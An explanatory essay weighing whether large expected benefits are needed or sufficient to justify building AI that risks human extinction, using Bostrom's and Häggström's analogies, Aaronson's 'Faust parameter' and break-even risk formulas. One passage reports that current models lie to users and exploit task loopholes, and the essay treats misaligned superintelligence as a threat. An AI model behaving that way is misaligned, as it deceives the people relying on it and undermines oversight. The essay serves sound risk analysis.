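# Whether a large expected upside is required to justify developing potentially catastrophic AI

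## What exactly is being asked?

Several companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than any that exist today. Some of the people building them believe they could end human life. Defenders of the work usually point to the benefits of success, such as cures for most diseases, much longer lives and great wealth. Often the same people hold both beliefs. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), for example, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies hope for a "dramatically better future" and warn of a real risk that AI development will outrun human control. Weighing the benefits against the risk raises two separate questions: whether benefits on that scale are necessary to justify the development, and whether they would be enough.

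Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems of their time and the work of building stronger ones. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A catastrophe here means human extinction or an equally bad and permanent outcome, such as machines holding the survivors captive forever. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not count, because the survivors could rebuild.

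In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes a taxi ride with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. He thinks Altman had the stronger duty to hold back because the driver, unlike Altman, knows the odds and asks the passengers first, and risks four lives rather than possibly eight billion.

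*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery may kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom argues that no path open to humanity is free of risk.

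The same arithmetic gives a sensible answer in both cases. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If each person in the taxi has 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death means an expected loss of 0.4 years, or about 146 days, each. They are right to refuse that risk when they would gain only five minutes. Suppose the patient would live six months without surgery and ten years after a successful operation, but has a 20% chance of dying during surgery. The operation gives an expected eight years of life, compared with six months without it, so the patient is right to accept it even though the risk of death is twenty times as high as in the taxi.

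The cases differ in the size of the gain and in what happens to those who decline. Passengers who decline arrive five minutes late, while a patient who declines soon dies. The outcome of declining is the baseline. For AI, the baseline is whatever would happen if nobody built the system, including the 170,000 deaths that occur each day and any war that a well-behaved superintelligence would have prevented.

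Häggström thinks that in the AI case, as in the taxi ride, the possible harm is many orders of magnitude greater than the intended benefit. That is a fair description of his main example, the release of one more chatbot. Bostrom, however, is weighing the arrival of a superintelligence that might cure ageing. So they disagree partly about what benefit AI would bring, which ethics alone cannot settle.

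### Why people take the danger seriously

An automated training process sets the billions of numerical weights in a modern AI. Developers do not write its goals by hand, and nobody can reliably tell from the weights how it will act in a new situation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute favours an international halt to the work. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) states that current models sometimes lie to their users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts. If a superintelligence had aims that clashed with human survival, people might be unable to correct it.

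Estimates of the danger differ widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Fortune (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a less severe event, an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of the world's people. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if slowly. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance of doom at 10% to 20% but calls all such figures wild guesses. Scribner (2026) reports both opinions in *Here's how AI could kill us all* and notes that no scientific method can determine the odds.

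Extinction is not the field's main worry either. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and the team's summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title question with "suggests not". But the survey asked what worried people most, and someone who worries most about misinformation may still put the chance of extinction at 5%, which is high for a harm of this size.

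### Necessity and sufficiency

The necessity claim is that only a very large upside can justify developing potentially catastrophic AI. The sufficiency claim is that a large enough upside does justify it. Neither claim implies the other, but people often confuse them because both make the size of the benefits sound decisive.

A large expected benefit can be necessary to justify a risky act without being sufficient, as in medicine. A surgeon should not open a patient's chest for a trivial benefit, and should not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however large the benefit. Häggström comes close to this position on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds a superintelligence, however good the expected results.

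The reverse combination appeals to people who think the world is already in great danger. Suppose that humanity has a 30% chance of dying out this century without advanced AI, and that a certain AI would remove that danger but carry a 10% risk of extinction of its own. Building it would raise the chance of survival from 70% to 90% and change nothing else, so the survivors would be no richer and live no longer than before. Someone who reasons this way can agree that a vast upside would be enough to justify building AI and still deny that one is necessary. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued along similar lines. Häggström reports that Aaronson would let AI development continue so long as the extinction risk stayed below 2%, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might save us from it. Aaronson calls such a personal limit the "Faust parameter".

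One can also reject both claims. The forum essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* dismisses economic growth and cures for disease as reasons to risk extinction, because they are worthless to the dead. The essay accepts the risk only if AI would lower the total danger of extinction or if the alternative would be a fate worse than extinction, such as a permanent world tyranny. A defender of the necessity claim will reply that survival is itself an enormous benefit, so the essay still requires a large upside. This reply has some force, but if every disaster avoided counts as a large upside, hardly anyone could deny the necessity claim, and it would give developers very little guidance.

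Both claims also need to specify a level of risk. Häggström points out that crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He puts that chance above one in 10<sup>30</sup>, but nobody needs a large expected benefit to justify crossing a street. The necessity claim is therefore interesting only for risks that are more than negligible, and most estimates of the risk from AI are about one per cent or higher. The economist Charles Jones lets the answer depend on the level of risk by asking under what conditions society should continue the rapid progress of AI and under what conditions it should stop.

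### What "large" can mean

An upside can be large in absolute terms and still be far too small to justify the risk, because the population that multiplies the benefit also multiplies the harm. An AI product that saved each of the eight billion people on Earth five minutes, once, would save about 76,000 years in total, or roughly a thousand human lifetimes. But if it also carried the taxi driver's 1% risk of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million.

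For that reason, the more useful measure is usually the size of a success relative to the baseline. Bostrom assumes that the average person now has 40 years left, and that medicine guided by a superintelligence could raise this to 1,400. On a simple count of years, success is worth 35 times the baseline. He also considers a disappointing success that adds only 20 years, for a total of 60. The ratio is then only 1.5, even though the absolute gain is huge, at 160 billion years of life across everyone alive.

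Finally, an upside may be large in expectation, meaning its size multiplied by its probability. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, the 1,400 years shrink to an expected 700, still far above the baseline of 40. The 60 years shrink to 30, and people would do better to decline. At a 10% risk, the 60 years shrink only to 54, and building is the better choice. So for someone who cares only about expected years of life, a 50% gain over the baseline can be enough to justify a serious risk. This weakens the necessity claim, unless "very large" includes a 50% gain.

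### What "justify" can mean, and for whom

A choice is prudent if it serves the interests of the person who makes it. The heart patient's decision is almost purely a matter of prudence. A choice is best overall if no alternative has better expected results, counting everyone's interests. A choice is permissible if it wrongs nobody, which is a separate test. A surgeon who kills one healthy visitor to supply organs for five dying patients saves four lives on balance, but the choice is impermissible because it wrongs the visitor.

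Bostrom mainly asks a question of prudence on behalf of the whole living population, namely which course would give people alive today the longest and best lives. According to a note in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, other important factors would bear on what is best all things considered. Scher and colleagues address what governments should tolerate when they write that a "10% chance of extinction is unacceptable". They set this limit without reference to the size of the benefits, and observe that societies take stringent measures against dangers hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. They want to postpone superintelligence until it is safe, perhaps for decades, so their alternative to building it now is a later attempt at better odds, whereas Bostrom's simplest calculation compares building it now with never building it.

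Any judgement about what is best overall depends on whose welfare counts. On the person-affecting view, the only benefits and harms that matter are those to people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. A cure for Alzheimer's disease in 2035 would count because it would help today's sixty-year-olds, but preventing future generations through extinction would not count as a loss to them, because they would never exist. On the impersonal view, the welfare of all possible future people matters, including those whose existence depends on our choice, so the loss from extinction would include happy lives that would have begun in 2300.

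How well the surgery analogy fits depends on which of these views one takes. Every person alive has a fatal condition, ageing, and will die within decades if they refuse the operation. Humanity as a whole doesn't have this condition because it replaces its members, and it may go on doing so for a very long time if nothing destroys it. On the impersonal view, the patient is humanity, which is much healthier than Bostrom's description suggests and has far more to lose.

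The answer can also depend on who is deciding. Humanity acting together could decline to build a superintelligence, so its baseline would be a world without one. A single state cannot guarantee that baseline, because others might build one anyway. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the US Treasury's argument that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A company can make the same argument about its competitors, and an employee about the colleague who would take over the work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thinks this reasoning is common. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he described researchers who see the hazards clearly but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create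 AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) adds that one person's share of the harm can be small compared with the personal benefits, even for someone who cares a great deal about humanity's future. A salary might therefore be enough to make the work prudent for an engineer, even if only a transformed world would make it worthwhile for humanity.

The question also depends on whether one release or the entire course of development has to be justified. Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model separately. If OpenAI may take a 2% risk with one model, it may presumably take the same risk with the next, and so may its rivals. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving 35 such releases is just under one half.

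## How large must the upside be for a given risk?

The taxi ride and the heart operation both came down to comparing two expected values, and the same comparison gives a general rule. Let *S* be the value of a successful outcome, *B* the value of the baseline and *C* the value of a catastrophe. If building the AI has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, it has a probability 1 − *p* of success, and building has the higher expected value when

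(1 − *p*) × *S* + *p* × *C* > *B*

Collecting the terms in *p* on one side gives *p* × (*S* − *C*) < *S* − *B*. Building is therefore the better bet as long as *p* is below

*p*\* = (*S* − *B*) / (*S* − *C*)

The break-even risk is the value success would add to the baseline, divided by the difference in value between success and catastrophe. If success adds little compared with what a catastrophe would destroy, the break-even risk is close to zero.

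Suppose that catastrophe means extinction, with a value of zero, and that the baseline carries no risk of catastrophe. The upside ratio, *k*, is the value of success divided by the value of the baseline. The break-even risk is then 1 − 1/*k*, so for a given risk *p*, *k* must exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

| Risk of catastrophe (*p*) | Upside ratio needed (*k*) | Extra life needed by someone with 40 years left |
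|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 5 months |
| 2% | 1.02 | 10 months |
| 10% | 1.11 | 4.4 years |
| 20% | 1.25 | 10 years |
| 50% | 2 | 40 years |
| 90% | 10 | 360 years |
| 97% | 33 | about 1,300 years |

The last column assumes that every year of life is worth the same and that success makes life longer but no better. Bostrom's ratio of 35 gives a break-even risk of 97.1%, and his example of a disappointing success, 60 years of life instead of 40, gives 33.3%. He also considers cases where success improves the quality of life. If each of the 60 years is twice as good as a year now, the ratio is 3 and the break-even risk rises to 66.7%. If each is ten times as good, the break-even risk is 93.3%.

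The ratio has to measure value, which may not increase in proportion to years of life. In the row for a 50% risk, a person with 40 years left breaks even by gaining another 40. But Bostrom observes that few people would risk their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, and that they might still refuse if the prize also included $10,000 or an extra year. For such people, twice as many remaining years are worth less than twice as much.

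*S* is also an average over every outcome that is not a catastrophe, including the disappointing ones. At a 10% risk, that average must reach 1.11. If half of those outcomes leave life as it would have been anyway, the other half must average 1.22. A developer who puts only the best case into the formula will overstate the risk worth taking.

### A small ratio and an enormous total

A 1% gain is small as a ratio but very large in absolute terms, because the baseline is everyone's whole future. Even if only people now alive count, eight billion people with 40 years left each have 320 billion years ahead of them, and 1% of that is 3.2 billion years. An AI could add that much by giving 40 more years to everyone who would otherwise die in the next 15 months. The product that saves everyone five minutes would fall short by a factor of more than 40,000.

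Häggström encounters the same ambiguity. He supposes that a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, which gives 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. The same risk takes an expected 21 minutes of life from each person with 40 years left. A product that gave everyone an extra hour of life would outweigh that loss, but one that gave them five minutes would not. Both figures are accurate, but the risk seems much worse when expressed as 8,000 deaths.

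So at the risks most people discuss, the total benefit has to be large, but the ratio does not. A developer facing a 1% risk has to promise a world that is only a little over 1% better for everyone, for the rest of their lives. That is still a demanding test for most products. A company with hundreds of millions of satisfied users has shown that its total benefit is large, but not that the ratio is above 1.01.

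### When the baseline is dangerous too

The table assumes that humanity would be safe without superintelligence, which hardly anyone believes. Bostrom expects the danger to humanity to grow even without superintelligence, as other powerful technologies emerge. Aaronson wrote in a March 2023 blog post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, that even before AI he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, from causes such as nuclear war, runaway climate change and ecological collapse.

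Let *q* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody builds the AI. The value of not building is then (1 − *q*) × *B*, where *B* now stands for a baseline that survives. If a successful AI would remove all the other dangers, building is better when

*k* > (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)

If the background risk is 10% and the AI risk is 5%, the required ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Building AI would still have the higher expected value if life after success were 5% worse than it would otherwise have been. Whenever the AI risk *p* is below the background risk *q*, the reduction in risk is enough to give building the higher expected value, even without new wealth or cures.

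This is a popular argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the debate over AI risk into chains of reasoning, lists six chains from five speakers in which superintelligent AI solves humanity's existential threats. Bostrom suggests it might help by advising on the consequences of major decisions, helping states avoid war and countering new bioweapons.

But a successful AI might leave some of the danger in place. Let *r* be the risk from other causes that remains if the AI is built and does not itself cause a catastrophe. The condition becomes

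*k* > (1 − *q*) / [(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)]

With the same 10% background risk and 5% risk from AI as before, an AI that halved the background risk would need a ratio of 0.997, so building it would be slightly better on safety alone. If it cut the background risk only to 8%, the required ratio would be 1.03. If it left the risk at 10%, the background risk would cancel out and the required ratio would be 1.05, as in a world with no other dangers. Background risk therefore lowers the required ratio only if the AI reduces that risk. To break even with no other benefit, the AI would have to cut it from 10% to about 5.3%.

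AI development might make the other dangers worse. Bostrom allows that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the means of making bioweapons or help start a major war, and Aaronson thought the chance of catastrophe had certainly not fallen with the rise of AI. If the other risks rose from 10% to 15%, the required ratio would be 1.11.

Aaronson still favoured going ahead, "with extreme caution". He gave the race to build generative AI around a 2% chance of playing a central part in humanity's extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity. On those figures the two effects at least cancel out, so any further benefit would favour building. However, his case depends on the difference between two small probabilities, both of them guesses. If the chance of AI saving humanity were 1% instead of 2%, AI would lower humanity's overall odds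 of survival, and its defenders would again have to show that it improved life by about 1%.

The timing of a catastrophe also matters. The formula treats a catastrophe in the baseline as if it struck immediately, but if people have 40 years left to live, a nuclear war in 20 years would take only 20 of them. A 10% chance of such a war therefore lowers the value of the baseline to 95% of its safe level, rather than 90%. A 5% chance that the AI kills everyone immediately causes the same expected loss, so the two options tie.

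Ignoring when extinction happens leads to absurd results. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) points out that any constant yearly risk of extinction, however small, makes extinction certain eventually. Over an unlimited future, *q* is therefore 1, the required ratio is zero, and any gamble short of certain death appears worth taking. But at a risk of one in 10,000 a year, humanity could expect to last another 10,000 years, and the formula would assign those years no value.

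### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some futures might be worse than no future at all. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader objected that it leaves out inescapable servitude, which might follow if a few powerful people got a superintelligence to obey only them. Another reader replied that servitude loses its economic purpose once machines do every job better than people, but granted that this would not prevent sadistic mistreatment.

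Suppose that a catastrophe is worth minus *c* times the baseline. With *c* = 5, it is as bad as five whole baseline futures would be good. If the baseline is safe, the condition for building is

*k* > (1 + *p* × *c*) / (1 − *p*)

At a 10% risk and *c* = 5, the upside ratio must exceed 1.67, compared with 1.11 when the catastrophe is extinction. The value of *c* is an average over all catastrophes, so it would equal 5 if nine in ten were extinction and the tenth were 50 times as bad as the baseline is good. Even a small probability of something sufficiently terrible can call for a large upside. A 1% risk with *c* = 100 requires a ratio of 2.02, slightly more than a 50% risk of extinction does.

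The same advances could raise both *k* and *c*. One of the readers noticed that medicine able to cure every disease could also be used to inflict fates far worse than any possible now. A regime that could keep people healthy for 1,400 years could keep its prisoners alive for just as long. If 1,400 years of misery are as bad as 1,400 years of good health are good, then *c* is 35. Bostrom's break-even risk of 97% would then fall to 49% if every catastrophe took this form, or to 88% if only one in ten did. So for a success as large as the one he imagines, the threat of such captivity lowers the acceptable risk but leaves it very high.

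### The Faust parameter

Aaronson's "Faust parameter" is a break-even risk for one particular benefit. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), he defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. His examples included what preceded the Big Bang and why there is anything at all. He confessed that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

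By the simple formula, a risk limit of 2% implies an upside ratio of about 1.02, meaning that the answers would add about 2% to the value of everything else people have to look forward to. For someone with 40 years left, that is worth about ten months of life, which many scientists might gladly give up for the answers. Across the world's population, a 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths. People who will never read the answers, or who would not care about them, would bear most of that loss.

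The 0.02 is the risk Aaronson would accept, *p*\*, but some readers took it for his estimate of the risk he faced, *p*. He replied that he had never said so, although the estimate he then gave of the chance that AI would play a central part in extinction was also about 2%. In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), he explained, tongue in cheek, that this estimate was the geometric mean of the 50% that his friends in the rationalist community, where fear of AI runs high, might consider sane and the 0.1% that all his other friends might. He added that it covered only the classic scenario of a runaway superintelligence, and that he thought a catastrophe that somehow involved AI was much more likely. If *p* and *p*\* are both 2%, the answers to the great questions are only just worth the gamble.

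Häggström treats this as a limit on the acceptable extinction risk from AI development, whatever its benefits, and attributes the 2% to the hope that AI will save us from other threats. Aaronson does express that hope in the same essay, but in his definition knowledge is the only benefit weighed against the risk.

The change affects what a limit of 2% implies. Suppose AI would remove a background risk of 10%. Someone who cared only about expected value would then accept an AI risk of up to 10%, even with no other benefit, and would find a limit of 2% far too strict. On Häggström's reading, a person who sets the limit at 2% must either expect AI to remove only about two percentage points of other danger and do little else, or want a wide margin of safety. Häggström does not state his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also declines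 to say how large an upside would justify a given risk, because he distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

### Which inputs carry the result

Over the range that most experts discuss, the required ratio changes little with *p*. It rises only from 1.11 to 1.25 as the risk doubles from 10% to 20%, the range that Scribner quotes from Hinton. Raising the risk from 90% to 97% more than triples the ratio.

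The value of success is a much bigger source of disagreement, even among people who picture the same future. Growiec and Prettner apply the same break-even rule to an economy that grows by 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it, discounting future welfare by 3% a year. The highest risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If the value falls fairly slowly, as logarithmic utility assumes, that risk is 45%, for an upside ratio of 1.83. If it falls somewhat faster, at a rate they consider realistic, the risk is 0.28% and the ratio is 1.003. If it falls faster still, the risk is about 0.001%. Hinton's 10% would be easily acceptable in the first case and about 36 times too high in the second.

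The ratio also depends on where the scale of value starts. Growiec and Prettner give death a value of zero and measure consumption from bare subsistence. If an ordinary life today is worth ten units, an improvement of two units gives a ratio of 1.2 and a break-even risk of 17%. If it is worth only two units, the same improvement gives a ratio of 2 and a break-even risk of 50%. People who think poorly of present life will therefore find it easier to justify the gamble. The baseline is worth more if declining now leaves open the chance to build a safer system later.

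What people stand to lose is worth even more if it includes things other than their own years of life. Häggström guesses that the average person, offered a life of 1,000 years, would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange. For someone with 40 years left, 1,000 years is 25 times as long, which gives a break-even risk of 96%. A person who refuses at 1% either sees almost no value in the extra 960 years or cares about something else, such as their children or the survival of humanity. Häggström has no survey to support his guess. But if he is roughly right, a better estimate of *p* would do little to settle the matter, because the dispute is over what people stand to lose.

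## How much risk would be worth taking for people alive today?

In his working paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom measures what people stand to lose only by the years of life they have left, and he concludes that very high risks can be worth taking. According to Häggström, this shocked readers who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing the risk of human extinction.

### The go/no-go model

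In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, humanity either launches a superintelligence immediately or never does. Without one, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from the worldwide life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding.

Bostrom supposes that, if the launch succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% and comes mostly from accidents and other external causes. At that constant risk, people would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). He considers this conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. In the online discussion of the paper, he admitted that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily". He wanted to show that life expectancy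 can rise even when the risk of catastrophe is high, because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied the opposite.

Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Launching the AI would raise average life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below about 97%. At 97%, people can expect to live another 42 years on average with the launch, compared with 40 without it.

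Bostrom also gives a general form, which allows for changes in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>)

*m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The weights *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are the quality of a year of life before and after. Someone with a constant yearly risk *m* lives 1/*m* years on average, so the baseline is worth *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub> and success is worth *q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>. The fraction in the formula is the baseline value divided by the success value, or 1/*k*. Bostrom's threshold is therefore the break-even risk, 1 − 1/*k*, with value measured in quality-adjusted years of life.

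The threshold is so high partly because the gain and the loss are both years of life. Jones (2023) similarly notes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that, in his economic models, longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so they can make up for it when extra consumption often cannot.

The probability *x* covers only deaths. A misaligned superintelligence, one with aims that conflict with ours, might leave some or all people alive. Bostrom infers that the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher than 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%. But that follows only if the survivors would have lives worth living, which they might not if the superintelligence held them captive.

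### A success that adds only twenty years

Another of Bostrom's cases matters more to the claim that a large expected upside is required than the 1,400-year case, which gets most of the attention. If success does little to slow ageing and gives people 60 more years instead of 40, launching still raises life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below one third.

A gain of twenty years is smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries, which is more than 25 years. If expected years of life are all that matters, that gain would justify a higher risk than the 10% to 20% that Hinton gives. Anyone who thinks that only a transformed world could justify such a risk has to reject one of the model's assumptions.

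One of these assumptions is that people would have only 40 years left without superintelligence. If ordinary medical research would raise that to 50 years, a success that gave people 60 years would justify a risk of only 17%. If ordinary research would raise it to 60, the AI would add nothing and no risk would be worth taking. The threshold for a success that gave people 1,400 years is much less sensitive to this assumption, and would still be 96% if people had 60 years left without superintelligence.

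The model also uses an average, which may hide who benefits. A commenter on Bostrom's paper imagined only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires getting the 1,400 years. The average lifespan would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the break-even risk would be about one in 78,000. But if one person in ten got the longer life and everyone else stayed at 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%, even though nine people in ten would be taking that risk without gaining any extra years.

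### Why a better prize soon stops mattering

If life after success lasts 1,400 years and is also twice as good as life now, the threshold for acceptable risk rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. If it is ten times as good, the threshold rises to 99.7%, so even a tenfold improvement in quality adds less than three percentage points.

When success is already worth many times the baseline, making it worth even more barely raises the break-even risk. At a ratio of 35, someone who declines the gamble keeps a thirty-fifth of what success would bring, so the break-even risk is about 97%. Making success ten times more valuable shrinks that share to one part in 350, but raises the break-even risk only to about 99.7%. By contrast, raising the ratio from 1 to 2 takes the break-even risk from zero to 50%.

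It therefore makes little difference to this calculation whether success would bring 1,400 years or a million. If Bostrom's figure is ten times too high, and people would live for only 140 years, the threshold is still 71%. The first few decades of extra life raise the threshold most, so a developer who also promises immortality adds little to the case for taking the risk. The result is similar when Bostrom allows people to wait for a safer system. Once life after success is good enough, people should mainly maximise their chance of reaching it, and the prospect of an even better life gives them hardly any more reason to hurry.

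### Counting later years for less

The calculations so far count a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about benefits the longer they have to wait for them, and economists represent this with a discount rate. Bostrom uses a medium rate of 3% a year, which makes a life with a yearly risk of death *m* worth 1/(*m* + 0.03) instead of 1/*m*. The value of the baseline falls from 40 years to the equivalent of 18.2, while the value of success falls much further, from 1,400 to 32.6. This lowers the ratio between them from 35 to 1.8 and the break-even risk from 97% to 44%.

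At that rate, even living forever would be worth only 33.3 discounted years. Someone who discounts the future this heavily should refuse a coin flip between immediate death and immortality, unless life would also become better. It is debatable whether people should discount their own future at all, given that the calculation already includes the risk of dying first. But the example shows that an infinitely long life need not have infinite value to the person living it.

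Bostrom also allows for diminishing marginal utility. Ten more years may matter a great deal to someone who would otherwise live for 30, and much less to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. He uses a curvature of 0.26, which means that a life of *n* years is worth *n* raised to the power 0.74. He bases this on health economics research, where estimates of the power usually fall between 0.65 and 0.85. Doubling a person's remaining years then multiplies their value by only 1.67. Someone with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between death and a longer life only if winning gave them about 102 years, instead of the 80 they would need without diminishing marginal utility.

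Solving Bostrom's equations for a choice between launching now and never launching gives these break-even risks:

| Life after success | All years count equally | 3% discounting | 3% discounting and curvature of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years, no better than now | 33% | 15% | 11% |
| 1,400 years, no better than now | 97% | 44% | 35% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good | 98.6% | 72% | 61% |
| 1,400 years, ten times as good | 99.7% | 94% | 88% |

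For the larger gains, the thresholds remain well above most estimates of the danger. The threshold for the modest gain of 20 years falls more, from one in three to about one in nine, which is near the bottom of Hinton's range. That gain could still justify a substantial risk, but someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 15% would now need a larger gain.

Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that a life of about seventy years is complete and further years add little. He suspects that this view reflects the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with old age today, all of which a successful superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value staying alive,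 but not of how much a person's nine-hundredth year would be worth.

Even someone who wants no extra years could have a reason to accept some risk. If success left lifespans at 40 years but made each year twice as good, the simple formula would give a break-even risk of 50%, or 9% if each year were a tenth better.

### What people want besides more years

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and a badly designed attempt to change the date could do more harm than good.

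Several readers were not satisfied with this. Bostrom told one of them that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his all-things-considered view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like a group of members in a parliament of moral theories, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" and says it lets Bostrom disown reckless advice as only the output of a calculation. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to postpone.

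Philosophers often work out the consequences of a theory they do not hold, so Bostrom can legitimately consider only people alive today. But he does not always keep to this restriction. As one commenter pointed out, in his conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if future generations do not count.

Häggström's other objection applies even if only existing people count. He argues that their preferences matter too, and that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. Bostrom does discuss how people care about one another. For example, a grandmother may want to delay superintelligence for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait for a safer version, while a young man may want to speed it up for the sake of his parents. Bostrom expects these effects to roughly cancel out. Häggström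 replies that Bostrom considers only affection among the living, and says that he also cares about future generations.

This reply is sound because concern for living relatives only changes how much each living person's years count, while a wish for humanity to outlast us adds a loss that occurs only if everyone dies. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that people have such preferences, but thought they belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk.

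A small change to the model shows how much they could matter. Suppose that a person values humanity's survival as much as *h* extra years of their own life, and that humanity would survive if nobody launched the AI. The baseline is then worth 40 + *h* and a success that brings *L* years is worth *L* + *h*, while extinction is still worth nothing. The break-even risk becomes

*x*\* = (*L* − 40) / (*L* + *h*)

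If *h* is 40, the threshold for a success worth 60 years falls from 33% to 20%, and if *h* is 140, it falls to 10%. For a success worth 1,400 years, an *h* of 40 lowers the threshold only from 97% to 94%. To bring it down to 10%, a person would have to value humanity's survival as much as 12,200 years of their own life. Caring about what happens after one's death therefore weakens the case for a modest upside much more than the case for an enormous one, and the more people care, the closer the necessity claim comes to being true.

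The same formula applies to the people who, Häggström guesses, would refuse a 1% risk for a life of 1,000 years. If they valued all those years equally, they would have to think humanity's survival worth 95,000 years of their own lives. That is hard to believe, so some of them may refuse to trade humanity's survival for any personal benefit, however large.

The commenters disagreed about how much people care whether humanity continues. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the simplest way did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Another imagined everyone in the world becoming infertile but otherwise living out a happy life, and thought practically any politician would call this a terrible catastrophe, although nobody alive would lose a year of life. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens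 than on people in the distant future. That is true, but a person can care much less about future generations than about their own family and still give up several years of life so that humanity continues.

Even a modest willingness to make sacrifices for later generations can delay the best launch date in Bostrom's model by years. One commenter reran the calculation, supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. In one typical case, the best date moved from eight months away to 11 years away.

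Repeating the gamble is also a problem. A critic in the same discussion objected that earlier generations could have used this reasoning to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. Suppose that five generations in turn accept a 30% risk of extinction for the chance to live 60 more years instead of 40. Each generation raises its own life expectancy by two years, but humanity has only a 17% chance of surviving all five gambles. A strict defender of the person-affecting view can reply that people who never exist lose nothing. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason not to rely on this view alone.

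### One shared risk or many separate risks

If all eight billion people took a treatment that gave each of them a 90% chance of 1,400 years of life and a separate 10% chance of death, almost exactly 800 million would die. A superintelligence that offered the same benefit with a 10% chance of killing everyone would carry the same risk for each person and the same expected number of deaths. The difference is that the treatment would leave over seven billion people alive, whereas the superintelligence would probably kill no one but could kill everyone.

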